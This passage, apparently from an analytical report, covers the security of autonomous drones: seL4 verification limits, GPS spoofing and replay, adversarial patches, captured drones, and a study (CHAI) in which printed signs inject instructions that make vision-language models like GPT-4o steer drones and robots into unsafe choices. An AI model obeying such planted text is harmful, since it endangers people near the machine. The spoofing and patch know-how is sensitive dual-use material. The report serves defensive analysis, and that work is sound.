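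The accounts differ on who was aboard. Rockwell Collins mentions an onboard safety pilot, and Klein and colleagues say that the aviation authorities required this pilot, who did not touch the controls. DARPA says that two test pilots were at the controls. Both can be true if a second pilot accompanied the safety pilot, but the descriptions by people who worked on the project confidently support the presence of only one pilot. The safety pilot could switch off the autonomous system and fly by hand, so the risk was smaller than DARPA suggests when it presents the flight as a sign that its researchers were willing to risk the pilots' lives. The engineers left out a new component that detects whether the helicopter is on the ground, because they thought it too dangerous to demonstrate an attack on it at low altitude, even with a pilot aboard. They tested it in a simulator instead.

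The flight demonstrated two attacks prepared in advance, one of them by Boeing itself. It showed that the defences worked on a real helicopter without making it harder to fly, but the six weeks of open-ended testing are better evidence that an attacker would fail.

In a separate demonstration of the quadcopter two months later, an attacker broke into the camera's virtual machine over Wi-Fi and tried to reach the rest of the system. In a version of the software with a known flaw, the attacker replaced the keys, locked out the real ground station and landed the quadcopter in "hostile territory". In the verified version, the attacker found only blank memory where the keys should have been, then crashed the virtual machine by overloading it. The quadcopter kept flying, and its operator restarted the camera software from the ground within seconds.

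In 2021 DARPA invited visitors to DEF CON, a hacker conference, to steal a drone protected by seL4. Heiser says nobody succeeded, and DARPA says nobody has hacked the system since. Neither says how many people tried or how long they had, so the challenge adds only a little to the red team's results.

### What the proofs leave out

Even a perfect proof about software depends on things outside the software, and HACMS did not prove everything about its own code. The main gaps were these:

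- The proofs take it for granted that the processor works as its specification describes. A chip may have a design error, or an attacker may disturb it physically or corrupt its memory by accessing it in unusual patterns. In such cases, Heiser writes, "all bets are off".
- A program can sometimes work out a secret from how long another program takes to do something. The proof that seL4 keeps data confidential does not cover these timing channels, so in principle a key might leak through one.
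- Nobody can prove that a radio message will arrive, because an enemy can jam the link or flood the receiver. The designers left such attacks out of their guarantees, and required the aircraft to follow a planned routine whenever the link failed.
- The helicopter's flight computer ran VxWorks, a commercial operating system without formal verification, because its hardware required it. Cofer and colleagues considered this acceptable since the mission computer stood between the flight computer and the outside world. That is reasonable for radio commands, but the flight computer also took readings directly from navigation sensors. The quadcopter's flight computer ran a verified system.
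- Most of the tool that generated the final software was unverified. In 2017 the researchers also had not finished proving that Ivory's compiler, which translates Ivory programs into the C language, always produces memory-safe code.

No single theorem joined these pieces either. Klein and colleagues say that the link between the architecture analysis and the kernel proofs was informal, and that their tools did not yet prove the security of a whole system. When they wrote, the complete chain of kernel proofs applied to a family of ARM processors, but the helicopter's mission computer used an Intel processor. DARPA says that the hackers were "mathematically guaranteed" to remain stuck in the camera's partition. They did remain stuck, but the proofs at the time did not guarantee it.

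### The price of a proof

Trying to close these gaps by proving more is expensive. seL4 is tiny by the standards of operating systems, at about 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code. Its first proof of functional correctness covered 8,500 lines of C and took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof script, according to Heiser, who helped create the kernel. The proofs have since grown to well over a million lines. Heiser argues that verification costs no more than traditional methods of building highly reliable software, but says the expense is justified only for a component that many systems can reuse.

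The effort of proving a program correct grows roughly with the square of the size of its specification. If the specification for the Little Bird's original 87,000 lines of mission software had been proportional to their length, a proof would have taken about (87/8.5)², or 105, times as much work as seL4's. That is more than 1,100 person-years, although the estimate is very crude. Engineers can reduce the work by dividing a program into modules. Splitting a specification of size n into k equal parts cuts the effort from n² to k(n/k)², which is n²/k. Heiser considers even this optimistic, because the parts need extra specifications for how they interact. Because the effort grows so quickly, the HACMS engineers verified a small kernel and used it to contain the rest of the software. AI systems that write proofs could change how much work a proof takes.

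By March 2026, seL4 was in use in national security systems and in electric cars from the Chinese company NIO. Some of the 2017 gaps had narrowed. A separate check now confirms that the program the compiler produces behaves as the proofs about the C code require, so nobody has to trust the compiler, which matters if a supplier might have tampered with it. Other gaps remained:

- The verification applied only to computers using a single processor core.
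- For the widely used 64-bit ARM processors, the proof of confidentiality was still unfinished, and Heiser expected it by the middle of the year.
- The version of seL4 that limits how much processor time each program can use had no proof yet. Heiser expected one in 2027. A drone needs such limits so that a runaway program cannot starve the flight controls.

Expertise is also scarce. seL4 comes without networking, file storage or device drivers, and most of the successful projects so far either worked closely with its creators or hired several graduates of their university. Heiser expects newer operating systems built on top of seL4 to make it easier to use. A government that orders ten thousand cheap drones may still struggle to find enough people who can use seL4 properly.

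### The complex part that engineers cannot wall off

HACMS could confine the camera software because the helicopter could fly safely without it. An autonomous weapon depends far more on its camera software, since the AI model that interprets the picture also selects the target. Engineers can isolate a compromised model so that it can't read the keys or rewrite the route, but isolation alone can't prevent it from selecting the wrong vehicle, because the weapon has to act on the model's output.

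The Little Bird's geo-fence suggests a partial remedy. Engineers can place a small, verified program between the AI model and the weapon that would block the weapon from firing outside a boundary, after a deadline or more than a set number of times. These limits would hold even if an attacker controlled the model completely. But no simple rule can establish that a vehicle targeted within those limits is a tank and not an ambulance.

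A proof would need a specification of which patterns of camera pixels count as a tank, and nobody knows how to write one. Heiser argues more generally that people's expectations of a system are informal, so nobody can ever prove that a specification captures all of them. Klein and colleagues warn that their method is less useful when security depends on large trusted components.

Klincewicz is therefore wrong that complex software must let a hacker take over the whole weapon. But an attacker who exploits a flaw in the targeting software may still be able to choose the weapon's victims, within whatever limits the simpler surrounding software can enforce.

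### Harmful orders in the correct form

Separation also doesn't stop a harmful order that arrives through the proper channel. In *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks*, Amorim, Taylor and colleagues (2025) study commands that are well formed and authenticated but still damage the drone. They note that a disgruntled employee might send such commands and that the HACMS design would let them through.

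Their examples come from MAVLink, a protocol with more than 300 commands that many civilian drones use. In one, the drone opens its parachute while climbing, although the documentation says it should not. In another, an attacker changes several flight settings, each to a value within its permitted range, but the combination makes the drone crash. In a third, the drone may follow instructions left over from an earlier mission after its pilot believes they are gone. Earlier researchers had reported many flaws of this kind, but software maintainers often did not regard them as problems and fixed few of them.

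The proposed defence is a monitor that checks each command against rules about the drone's current state, such as whether it is climbing, before the flight software receives the command. An attacker who controlled the drone's network software might bypass the monitor, so Amorim and colleagues use seL4 to isolate that software from the monitor and the flight controls.

The monitor caught all three kinds of attack, but only in a simulator, and the researchers had written rules with those attacks in mind. The test shows that the design can enforce a rule somebody has thought of, but it is little evidence that the design can stop harmful commands nobody has foreseen. The extra protection also raised the average message delay from 3.4 to 4.1 milliseconds with the autopilot program ArduPilot, and from 1.0 to 6.9 milliseconds with another, PX4. Most of the increase came from the separation rather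 than the monitor, and the researchers think better engineering could reduce it.

Strict rules may also block a useful order. Amorim and colleagues give the example of a skilled pilot who opens the drone's parachute at the "wrong" moment to slow it and avoid a head-on crash. Such exceptions matter more in war, where a commander may want to fly a drone into the ground to keep it from the enemy, or send it through dangerous weather because soldiers are about to die.

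### The authorised user

The designers of the HACMS aircraft decided at the start that an authorised user may issue any command, including one that destroys the aircraft. Cofer and colleagues explain that it would be a mistake to limit in advance what a legitimate user may do with a military drone, "so we must assume that all commands sent by an authorized user are legitimate". They acknowledge that if an attacker takes over an authorised user's identity, there is no straightforward way to limit the damage.

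The Little Bird's geo-fence put one restriction on its operators by also rejecting forbidden routes from the ground station. But somebody had to program the boundary before the flight, and a person with the power to change it could remove the restriction or draw a new boundary around a different town.

No proof about the software can remove the designers' assumption that anyone able to send a valid order is loyal. Such a proof only describes how the program responds to what it receives. If a loyal officer and a disloyal one can both send the same order with the correct tag, the drone receives exactly the same digits from either. If everything else it has received is also the same, any program that obeys the loyal officer will obey the disloyal one too.

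Engineers could make the drone require further authorization, such as a second officer's approval, and prove that it never attacks without it. The proof would show that the drone had received the approval, but not that whoever gave it was acting for the rightful commander.

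## Can an enemy steer the machine by deceiving its sensors?

A drone that has no radio link and accepts no orders after take-off is protected against some kinds of hijacking but not all. An enemy has no command signal to jam, no messages to imitate, and no message-reading software to exploit.

But the drone still has to find its way and recognise its target, and its sensors pick up any signals that reach them, including the enemy's. *Electronic Warfare Cyberattacks, Countermeasures and Modern Defensive Strategies of UAV Avionics* (Yu, Kolotylo and colleagues, 2025) treats false navigation signals as an attack on how a drone functions, separate from attacks on its link to the command centre. Cutting that link also means, as Klincewicz pointed out, that nobody can tell the drone about a change of circumstances, such as a ceasefire. Nor can anyone recall the drone if it is following false signals.

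### Cutting the link or keeping recall

One compromise between a full command link and none is a receiver that accepts only a single authenticated message, "stop". An attacker could jam this receiver, or end the mission with a stolen key, but could not use it to redirect the drone. The software that reads one short message of fixed length could also be small enough for formal verification.

Jamming limits how often commanders can stop a deceived drone. If they notice a fraction q of deceived drones in time, and jamming blocks a fraction j of the stop messages they send, the fraction of deceived drones that nobody stops is 1 − q(1 − j). For example, if commanders notice half of the deceived drones and jamming blocks four in five messages, nine in ten carry on. Radio silence also lowers q, because a silent drone sends nothing that would show its commanders where it is.

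A stricter design would let the drone attack only while it keeps receiving authenticated permission. Jamming would then prevent an attack, which would protect civilians if something had gone wrong but would also let any enemy with a jammer defeat the weapon. Armed forces have a strong reason to reject this design, because they want autonomy largely so that their drones keep working under jamming. The less an army can rely on recalling a drone, the more it has to rely on the drone's own sensors to resist deception.

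### How a false signal shifts a position

Each satellite in GPS and similar systems broadcasts a signal that includes the time it was sent. The receiver records when the signal arrives and multiplies the travel time by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite. A signal from a satellite 20,000 kilometres away takes about 67 thousandths of a second to arrive.

Three distances would be enough to fix a position near the ground if the receiver had a perfect clock. Since it doesn't, it treats its own clock error as a fourth unknown and uses at least four satellites. For each satellite i, it solves

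ρᵢ = |x − sᵢ| + cb

where ρᵢ is the measured distance, x is the receiver's position, sᵢ is the satellite's position, c is the speed of light and b is how far the receiver's clock runs ahead.

Light travels about 300 metres in a microsecond. If an attacker replaces one satellite's signal with a copy that arrives a microsecond late, the receiver overestimates its distance from that satellite by about 300 metres and adjusts its calculated position to fit. If every signal is late by the same amount, the position doesn't change, because the receiver attributes the delay to its own clock. A skilled spoofer therefore gives each signal a different delay, chosen so that all the signals fit one false position. A receiver that checks the signals against one another then finds no contradiction.

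Jamming is much easier than spoofing, because satellite signals are extremely weak when they reach the ground. But a jammed receiver indicates that it has no position, so the drone can switch to another method, while a spoofed receiver gives the wrong position with no sign of a fault.

This also weakens a geo-fence like the Little Bird's. If spoofing shifts the aircraft's reported position by ten kilometres, the effective boundary shifts by the same distance, even though the proof that the software enforces the boundary is still valid.

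### The Texas test

On 19 June 2012, researchers from the University of Texas used false GPS signals to move a drone at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys (2012) describe the test in *Drone Hack*. They carried it out at the invitation of the Department of Homeland Security. The drone was a Hornet Mini, an unmanned helicopter of a kind that police forces used, and it weighed about 4.5 kilograms. It steered by civil GPS, which has no encryption or authentication.

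The helicopter hovered about 18 metres above the ground while the spoofer transmitted from a hilltop 620 metres away. At first the false signals matched the real ones to within a few metres. They were slightly stronger, so the receiver locked on to them. The researchers then moved the false position away from the true one.

The autopilot worked as designed. When the false signals indicated that the helicopter was rising, the autopilot made it descend. Suppose the autopilot is ordered to hold position x*, but the receiver reports the true position plus an error d. The autopilot moves the helicopter until the reported position equals x*, so the helicopter ends up at x* − d.

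The Hornet Mini measured its height with an altimeter instead of GPS, but its navigation software still used the vertical speed from GPS to predict where the helicopter would be next. This was enough for false GPS signals to force it down. A designer who relies on one sensor to protect against another has to check every calculation that uses the unreliable sensor.

The test showed a crude takeover. Shepard and colleagues claim only short-term control, and a safety pilot stood by to stop the helicopter from drifting out of control. They say it is easy to crash a drone this way but hard to steer one precisely. To put the helicopter at a chosen point, the attacker has to know its true position to within metres and the position it is trying to reach. On a real mission, the position it is trying to reach keeps changing, and the enemy may have to guess it.

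*Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control Via GPS Spoofing* (Kerns, Shepard and colleagues, 2014) analysed how an attacker could first capture a drone's receiver and then control the drone, including one already moving. The method relied on a simplified model of how a drone responds, so a drone with different software might respond differently.

Later work supports the view that control is possible but difficult. For *An Experimental Study of GPS Spoofing and Takeover Attacks on UAVs* (2022), Sathaye, Strohmeier and colleagues built a GPS signal generator that a person could operate with a keyboard or joystick, and tested it on popular DJI and Autel drones in a closed chamber. The drones were still vulnerable to spoofing, but to take one over completely, an attacker had to adjust the signals carefully in real time.

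Such an attack requires more expertise than money. According to a press account on the website of the University of Texas Radionavigation Laboratory, the hardware for the 2012 test cost around $1,000, but the software took four years to develop. The researchers estimated at the time that more than 100 academics could build a similar device within a year. Sathaye's team has since released its software to other scientists, which makes an attack easier.

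None of this shows that an enemy could do the same to a well-protected military drone. Unmanned Systems Technology's *Adaptive Flight And University Of Texas Carry Out GPS Spoofing Tests* (2012) describes the White Sands target as unprotected and the conditions as ideal. Iran claims that it captured an American RQ-170 by spoofing, but Shepard and colleagues consider that claim highly questionable.

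### Authenticated signals and the replay problem

Military GPS signals are encrypted, and an enemy without the key cannot generate them. Shepard and colleagues thought they would be "incredibly difficult to spoof". One weakness is that a drone's software may fall back on civil GPS when it loses the military signal. An enemy can then jam the military signal and spoof the civil one.

Civil signals can carry authentication too. A satellite can add a digital signature to the data it broadcasts, or insert unpredictable marks into the code that the receiver uses for timing. In 2012, the proposals for GPS were still years from use and would have let a receiver check each signal once every five minutes. Europe's Galileo satellites have since begun to sign the data in their civil signal.

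Authentication proves who produced a signal, but a navigation receiver calculates its position from when the signal arrives. An attacker can therefore mislead the receiver by recording genuine signals and rebroadcasting them at higher power. This doesn't require breaking any encryption, and every signature will still be correct. The counter that exposes replayed commands would not help, because the receiver may pick up only the stronger copy.

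The equation above shows what happens. If the attacker's antenna is at point a, the signals it collects contain the distances from a to the satellites. Rebroadcasting adds the same delay τ to all of them, so the receiver measures

ρᵢ = |a − sᵢ| + c(b + τ)

and concludes that it is at a, with a clock error of b + τ. The drone takes the attacker's antenna for its own location. An attacker who can separate the satellites' signals and delay each one differently has a wider choice of false positions.

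Replay does leave traces. According to an article in GPS World, a trade magazine, a simple repeater is likely to cause a sudden jump in position, which could alert the user. The added delay, τ, also looks like a jump in the receiver's clock. If the antenna is three kilometres from the drone, τ is at least 10 microseconds. A clock accurate to one part in a billion takes nearly three hours to drift that far, so a drone carrying one could treat the jump as a warning. A drone with a cheap clock might not be able to tell the jump from ordinary drift.

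### Checking where the signal comes from

Real satellites are spread across the sky, but a lone spoofer sends all its signals from one place, often near the ground. A drone with several antennas can compare where signals come from and reject those that share a direction. It can also combine its antennas to cancel signals from that direction, which also helps against jamming. In general, n antennas can cancel at most n − 1 directions, so an enemy can respond with more transmitters.

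Antennas add weight and cost, which matters for small drones. In *SemperFi*, Sathaye, LaMountain and colleagues present a single-antenna receiver meant to recover the genuine signals during an attack and estimate the true position from them. The receiver builds on a failsafe that most drones already have.

A receiver can also monitor for unusual radio power, but a careful spoofer needs only slightly more power than the real signals. The receiver can check for distortion where real and false signals overlap, but reflections from buildings and hillsides cause similar distortion. Shepard and colleagues wrote in 2012 that even the most effective defences were not foolproof.

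### Navigating without satellites

An inertial navigation system takes in no radio signals. It measures the drone's acceleration and rotation and adds up the changes since the last known position, so errors add up too. If an accelerometer has a constant error e, the estimated position is off by ½et² after t seconds. With an error of a thousandth of the acceleration due to gravity, or 0.0098 metres per second squared, the estimate is off by 18 metres after one minute and almost 1.8 kilometres after ten. A sensor a hundred times better would be off by only 18 metres after ten minutes, but it would be far more expensive. Errors in measuring rotation add to the position error, and their effect grows roughly with the cube of time.

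Most drones therefore use satellites to correct the inertial system and the inertial system to check the satellites. This catches a sudden jump in the GPS position. But if the software allows for an accelerometer error of a thousandth of gravity, it can't distinguish that error from a false GPS track that accelerates away from the true one at the same rate. A spoofer could shift the drone by the same 1.8 kilometres in ten minutes. Better sensors, and careful calibration before the drone comes within the enemy's range, shrink this margin but do not eliminate it.

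In *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals*, Bhatti and Humphreys found the same problem at sea. Although modern ships have many high-quality navigation sensors, an attacker could disguise a gradual GPS deception as the effect of changing ocean currents.

In *Context-Aware Operational Security for Autonomous Drones*, Tufekci and Tunc (2026) describe a detector they built that runs on the drone itself and checks for abnormal sequences of sensor readings and commands. They report 98 percent accuracy in identifying GPS spoofing and three other types of attack.

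If that figure meant a false alarm in 2 percent of checks, a detector that checked once a second would raise about 12 false alarms in a ten-minute flight. Engineers could require several alarms in a row, but this would give a slow attack more time. Accuracy on a fixed set of attacks is also weak evidence of how well the detector would catch an enemy who has studied it and shapes the deception to avoid it. When the detector raises an alarm, it makes the drone take an action such as landing or returning to base, so an enemy who can trigger alarms can end the mission.

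A drone can also check its position with a camera by comparing the ground below it with stored images. To deceive it, an enemy would have to alter many landmarks over a large area. But cameras work poorly in fog and darkness, and over open water or fresh snow the drone may find nothing to match. The Texas researchers explain in Scientific American's *Better Security Measures Are Needed Before Drones Roam the U.S. Airspace* that drones rely most on GPS for navigation because, unlike the other devices, it stays accurate in all weather.

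An enemy would find it very hard to steer precisely a drone that combines all these methods and distrusts the satellites when the methods disagree, but would still have a good chance of making it miss.

### Ukrainian drones over the Baltic

Drones that Ukraine sent against Russian ports in 2026 provide the best-known recent evidence from war. In March, they came down in all three Baltic states within about 48 hours. Military Times' *Ukrainian drones hit all three Baltic States* (2026) reports that one struck the chimney of an Estonian power station less than 50 kilometres from Ust-Luga, a Russian port that Ukraine was attacking that night. On 7 May, two drones hit a fuel depot in Latvia, 40 kilometres from the Russian border. On 19 May, a NATO fighter shot down another over Estonia. At least four more strayed into Baltic airspace in one night in November (Sytas and Golubkova, *Baltic nations,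 Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes*, 2026).

Russian interference very probably caused at least some of these diversions, but it is much less certain that Russia chose where the drones went. Ukraine's foreign minister said of the Latvian strike that Russian electronic warfare was "deliberately diverting" the drones. Höller (2026), in *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation*, calls this the strongest public confirmation yet that Russia uses the tactic. But Ukraine had just hit a friendly country, so it had an obvious interest in blaming Russia.

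Other officials were more cautious. In March, Western officials described the incursions as accidents. Estonia's defence minister said that the drone over his country had "most likely" changed course after jamming, according to WTOP News' *The Baltic flank is now a live escalation zone* (2026). Global News' *NATO jet shoots down Ukrainian drone in Estonian airspace* (2026) reports that the Estonian military mentioned both spoofing and jamming. The difference matters because a jammed drone drifts wherever its remaining sensors lead it, to a destination nobody chose.

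Spoofing doesn't have to be aimed at a particular drone. A transmitter that protects a port can feed the same false position to every receiver in range. Each drone then turns according to its own planned route, and some may end up in Estonia without anyone in Russia intending it. The long distances also leave plenty of room for error. Some targets were up to 1,000 kilometres from Ukrainian territory, a flight of over five and a half hours for a drone travelling at 180 kilometres an hour.

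The numbers fit this explanation slightly better. Ukraine sent about 2,500 drones towards the eastern Gulf of Finland in one week in late March, according to Finnish military figures reported by the Polish business site Forsal.pl in *Ukraińskie drony spadły na kraje NATO. Sąsiad Rosji traci cierpliwość*. The strays found in NATO countries around that time were a tiny fraction of these. A chimney and four empty fuel tanks would also be odd targets for Russia to choose. This is weak evidence, though, because Russia might redirect only a few drones and might care more about the political effect than about what they hit. Latvia's defence minister lost his job over the May strike, and the government fell soon afterwards.

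A recording of the false signals or a navigation log from a wreck could settle the matter. Without one, the Baltic incidents are strong evidence that an enemy can push long-range drones off course, but weak evidence of takeover.

### Decoys and adversarial patches

Once a drone reaches the right valley, it still has to identify the right vehicle. Armies have used dummy tanks and guns for generations, and autonomous weapons give these decoys a new use. An enemy who knew how a drone like the one in the Swedish test ranked its targets could build a decoy that always ranked first. That decoy might only defeat the attack by making the drone waste its explosive, but an enemy who placed it beside a hospital to provoke a massacre would in effect be choosing the drone's target.

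An adversarial patch is a printed pattern that makes an AI model misread the scene. Unlike a decoy, which looks like a tank to people as well, the pattern means nothing to a person. It works on models that nobody has tampered with, so the attacker does not need to poison the training data.

A simplified image-recognition model shows why such patterns exist. Suppose it multiplies the brightness of each pixel by a weight wᵢ, adds up the results, and reports a tank if the total is high enough. An attacker brightens or darkens every pixel by a small amount ε, depending on the sign of its weight. The total then changes by ε × Σ|wᵢ|. With a million pixels, changes too small for a person to see can add up to a large effect. A patch works similarly but concentrates much larger changes in one small area. Real models are more complicated, but attackers can search for effective patterns by testing many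 candidates.

Shrestha, Ababneh and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies*, warn that such changes could make a drone swerve to avoid obstacles that do not exist. However, faint changes to an image often stop working outdoors, where light and camera angle vary. Patches are more reliable in these conditions, but they must be large enough for the camera to see and work from any direction the drone might approach.

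Engineers can prove that a model resists patches up to a certain size. One method divides the picture into many overlapping pieces, labels each piece separately, and takes a vote. If a patch can touch at most k pieces, it can switch at most k votes from the leading answer to a rival, which cuts the lead by at most 2k. When the lead is greater than 2k, no patch of that size can change the result, whatever is printed on it. The method is less accurate on ordinary pictures, since each piece shows only part of the scene, and the guarantee doesn't cover larger patches.

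### Written signs that redirect robots

Some newer robots use vision-language models, AI models that take in pictures and text and answer in words. These models can handle situations their designers did not foresee, but they can also read text that appears in the pictures. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker could redirect such a robot by putting a sign in front of its camera.

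The attacker never touches the robot or its software, but knows the robot's task and the standing instructions given to its model, and can test many signs on the same model beforehand. An AI model proposes short phrases, and the attacker records them with their results. A search program then looks for the combination of phrase and colours that works best across a set of pictures.

The researchers attacked two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller InternVL2.5 8B, in three simulated or recorded settings:

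- A drone had to make an emergency landing on one of two roofs, and the sign was on the dangerous one.
- A drone using a program called CloudTrack had to find a particular police car, and the attacker put a label on a different car.
- A self-driving car using a program called DriveLM had to choose what to do at places such as a crossing with people on it.

The researchers also printed signs on paper and tested them on a small robotic vehicle that should have stopped for another vehicle ahead. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model gave the answer the attacker wanted. For the first three rows, the researchers tested the signs on pictures they had not used to design them.

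| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency landing | 0 | 71 | 22 | 52 |
| Finding the police car | 0 | 91 | 15 | 67 |
| Driving | 2 | 82 | 33 | 51 |
| Real robot, sign on the vehicle ahead | 4 | 88 | 17 | 54 |
| Real robot, sign beside the route | 4 | 93 | 17 | 42 |

The effect on GPT-4o is large and consistent. InternVL's results are harder to interpret because the model often gave the attacker's answer even without a sign. In the driving task, the sign made that answer only 18 percentage points more common. Burbano and colleagues suggest that their signs carried over better to new pictures with GPT-4o because it reads text better, so a more capable model is not necessarily safer.

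In one test on the real robot, GPT-4o noted that the robot could hit something if it moved forward, but told it to proceed because a sign on the vehicle ahead read "PROCEED ONWARD". In a simulated full flight, the drone always chose the safe roof when there was no sign. When a sign on the dangerous roof declared it safe, the drone landed there in 92 percent of runs.

Wording mattered most. With GPT-4o in the landing task, a poorly chosen phrase worked about 6 percent of the time even in the best colours. Good phrases in plain colours worked 26 percent of the time, and the best combination reached 73 percent. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked in examples from the driving task, so people nearby might not realise what a sign was for.

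These experiments were very different from a weapons test, because the tasks were civilian and the real robot was a small laboratory vehicle. Both models are now well behind the best available, and newer ones may be better or worse at ignoring such signs. An enemy might also struggle to obtain a military model, or its instructions, to practise on. The attack also requires a model that understands language, so a simpler program that only recognises the shapes of vehicles cannot follow a written command.

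### How far the defences have got

For future work, Burbano and colleagues suggest filtering out text in the picture or suspicious instructions in the model's output, training models to resist malicious signs, and extending the provable defences against patches. They doubt that robots can demand authentication from everyone who gives them instructions, because a robot on a public street has to respond to strangers, such as a road worker holding a stop sign.

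A weapon can ignore written orders more safely than a car can, because its commander's orders can arrive with authentication and it has no reason to obey a poster. But it cannot ignore all writing and symbols, because some of them help identify what it is looking at. The label that fooled CloudTrack read "POLICE SANTA CRUZ", and the model treated it as evidence about the car, not as an order. A weapon has to treat a red cross on a vehicle as evidence too, though an enemy can paint one on a troop carrier or paint over the one on an ambulance.

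DARPA's programme SABER, short for Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness, aims to create a red team that specialises in attacking AI on military ground vehicles and aircraft. The agency wants the team to combine physical changes to the scene with adversarial patterns, cyber-attacks and electronic warfare, which is sensible because an enemy would combine them too. But the programme is meant to find weaknesses, and somebody still has to fix them. If a red team fails to fool an AI model that recognises targets, another attacker might still succeed, because there is no proof about the model like those about the Little Bird's kernel.

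### Why nobody can fully specify correct perception

More effort alone would not supply the missing proof, because whether a target recogniser is correct depends on the world outside the program. With seL4, the code and the specification are both mathematical objects that a computer can compare. A target recogniser is correct if it reports a tank when there is a tank in front of it, but the program receives only an image.

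Suppose a tank and a good decoy produce exactly the same image. Any program that receives only this image, however much it is improved, must give the same answer for both, so it will be wrong about one of them. A specification could define the right answer for every image, but its writers would have to choose in advance whether the program gets the tank or the decoy wrong.

Engineers can require the program's answer to stay the same when someone adds a small patch or the light changes, and for some models they can prove that it does. But a program could meet both requirements and still be wrong, for example by calling every object a tank. The concepts also lack sharp boundaries, since whether a vehicle is a lawful target can depend on who is inside, where it is going, and whether its crew is trying to surrender.

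Adding sensors reduces the number of different situations that look the same to the machine. A plywood tank may fool a camera but not a heat sensor, and a heated one may still look wrong on radar. An enemy can build a decoy that deceives all three, but each addition makes it more expensive and harder to move. Designers can make the deception cost more than the weapon it diverts, which would be a form of economic immunity, but an enemy who wants the weapon to destroy a particular hospital may be willing to pay.

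## What can an enemy do with a captured machine?

An enemy who wants to deceive a weapon's sensors or forge its orders can learn a great deal by taking one apart. Someone attacking by radio has to work from a distance against a moving target, and may get only one attempt. A captor can attach laboratory instruments to the machine's circuits and repeat an experiment for months, and may have another drone to use if the first is ruined.

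Capture also breaks assumptions behind other defences. If the drone checks its orders with a secret key, it has to carry that key on board, where a captor may be able to extract it. The seL4 proofs assume that the processor works correctly, but a captor can physically tamper with it.

Armed forces often lose drones. The US lost at least 45 MQ-9 Reapers, about a quarter of its fleet, in its 2026 war with Iran, according to a Washington Post count cited in *Iran says it downed US-made MQ-9 drone over southern Hormozgan province* (Abushamala, 2026). In August, Iranian state media showed an underground store of wrecked Reapers and an Israeli Hermes 900 drone that looked largely intact (Dursun, 2026, *İran, savaş sırasında düşürdüğü ABD-İsrail'e ait uçak ve İHA'ların kalıntılarını sergiledi*). The footage is evidence that Iran had the aircraft, but not that its engineers had read anything stored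 in them.

An enemy can capture even a drone built to blow itself up. In March 2026, people in Iraq filmed an intact drone that looked like a LUCAS, a cheap American attack drone, though NDTV's *Did US Kamikaze Drone Fail Mission?* does not confirm the identification. OSMP (2026), an online catalogue of munitions, identifies a LUCAS in an image dated 2 March, with what appears to be a Starlink satellite antenna attached. It also says that LUCAS drones can communicate with one another in flight. A captured one might therefore hold keys to that network as well as to its own command link.

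### The stealth drone that Iran captured in 2011

The best-known capture is of an RQ-170 Sentinel, a stealth reconnaissance drone that the CIA was operating from Afghanistan. In early December 2011, Iran announced that it had the aircraft, and a few days later it showed the drone on television with little visible damage. Iran said its cyberwarfare unit had taken control of the drone and landed it near Kashmar, in north-eastern Iran.

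An anonymous Iranian engineer gave The Christian Science Monitor a more detailed account. He said that his colleagues had jammed the drone's control links, which left it flying on autopilot, and then used false GPS signals to make it land in Iran as if it had reached its home base. The newspaper's follow-up, *Did Iran hijack the beast*, reports that American experts doubted Iran could do this, though none of the technical obstacles was impossible to overcome. *Iran's Alleged Drone Hack* (2011), from the UT Radionavigation Laboratory, quotes a similar view from WIRED magazine, that the claim was plausible but the attack much harder than Iran had suggested.

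The American military blamed a malfunction, according to Silicon UK's *Iranians Claim Hack Brought Down US Drone Spy Plane*. A senior official told Fox News that the hijacking claim was "ludicrous". But officials first said the missing drone had been on a mission over western Afghanistan for the NATO-led force there, and only later acknowledged that it belonged to the CIA.

The physical evidence doesn't settle the dispute. One American analyst argued that an engine or navigation failure would have left more damage, so the cause must have been either an electronic attack or a fault in the command system. But some US officials said the drone had broken into three pieces, which Iran had reassembled and painted. Aeronautical engineers objected to the spoofing story, saying that the RQ-170 navigated mainly by inertial sensors. Their objection is strong if the drone ignored GPS, but weaker if it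 used GPS to correct those sensors, as most drones do.

Iran therefore certainly captured the drone, but may not have taken it over in flight. A flight log could show whether the drone had navigated by a false position, but neither government is known to have published one.

Iran's claims about what it learned are also hard to check. In 2012 the Revolutionary Guards said they had extracted all the drone's data. In 2013 they released video that they said came from the drone, apparently showing a landing at Kandahar. Even if the video is genuine, it doesn't show they obtained keys or flight software. In 2014 Iran displayed a copy of the aircraft that people familiar with the original dismissed as a mock-up. But Iran did eventually build a flying drone with a similar shape. Israel shot one down in 2018, and an Israeli general called it quite advanced and said it imitated Western technology.

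TechCentral.ie's *US spy drone 'tricked' into Iran landing by GPS spoofing* reports that the Iranian engineer also said his team had worked out its methods by studying older American drones that Iran had captured or shot down. Nobody has verified his claim, but studying captured drones is a sensible way to prepare an attack.

The US has learned from captured drones too. Jacobs reports in *US military deploys low-cost "Lucas" drone built from reverse-engineered Iranian tech* that a Pentagon team designed the LUCAS by reverse-engineering an Iranian Shahed recovered from Ukraine. American forces then used it in combat for the first time against Iran, according to Simkins (2026) in *US confirms first combat use of LUCAS one-way attack drone in Iran strikes*. Copying a drone's design doesn't give a captor command of the original owner's drones, which requires other things from inside the machine.

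### What a captor looks for

A captor who finds a secret key that other drones share can send them orders with correct tags. A key that belongs only to the captured drone still lets the captor pretend to be that drone and send false reports to its base.

The machine's stored data may also be valuable. *Unfolding Challenges in Securing and Regulating Unmanned Air Vehicles* (Rout and Kumar, 2025) notes that civilian drones keep flight logs, planned waypoints and telemetry in onboard memory or on removable cards. On a military drone, the start of a stored route could show the enemy where the launch crew is, and the rest could show which way the next drone is likely to come.

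The captor can also copy the software and search it for vulnerabilities. An attack that works on the captured drone will usually work on every other drone running the same version, and the captor can practise it before trying it on one in flight.

Finally, the drone must carry its AI model in a form that its computer can run, and a captor who gets past the protection can run it too. This removes one of the main obstacles to the attacks on perception. An enemy can test thousands of decoys against the actual model, or use its weights to calculate which changes to an image would mislead it most. The enemy can do this without altering any drone still in service.

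### Protecting what is inside

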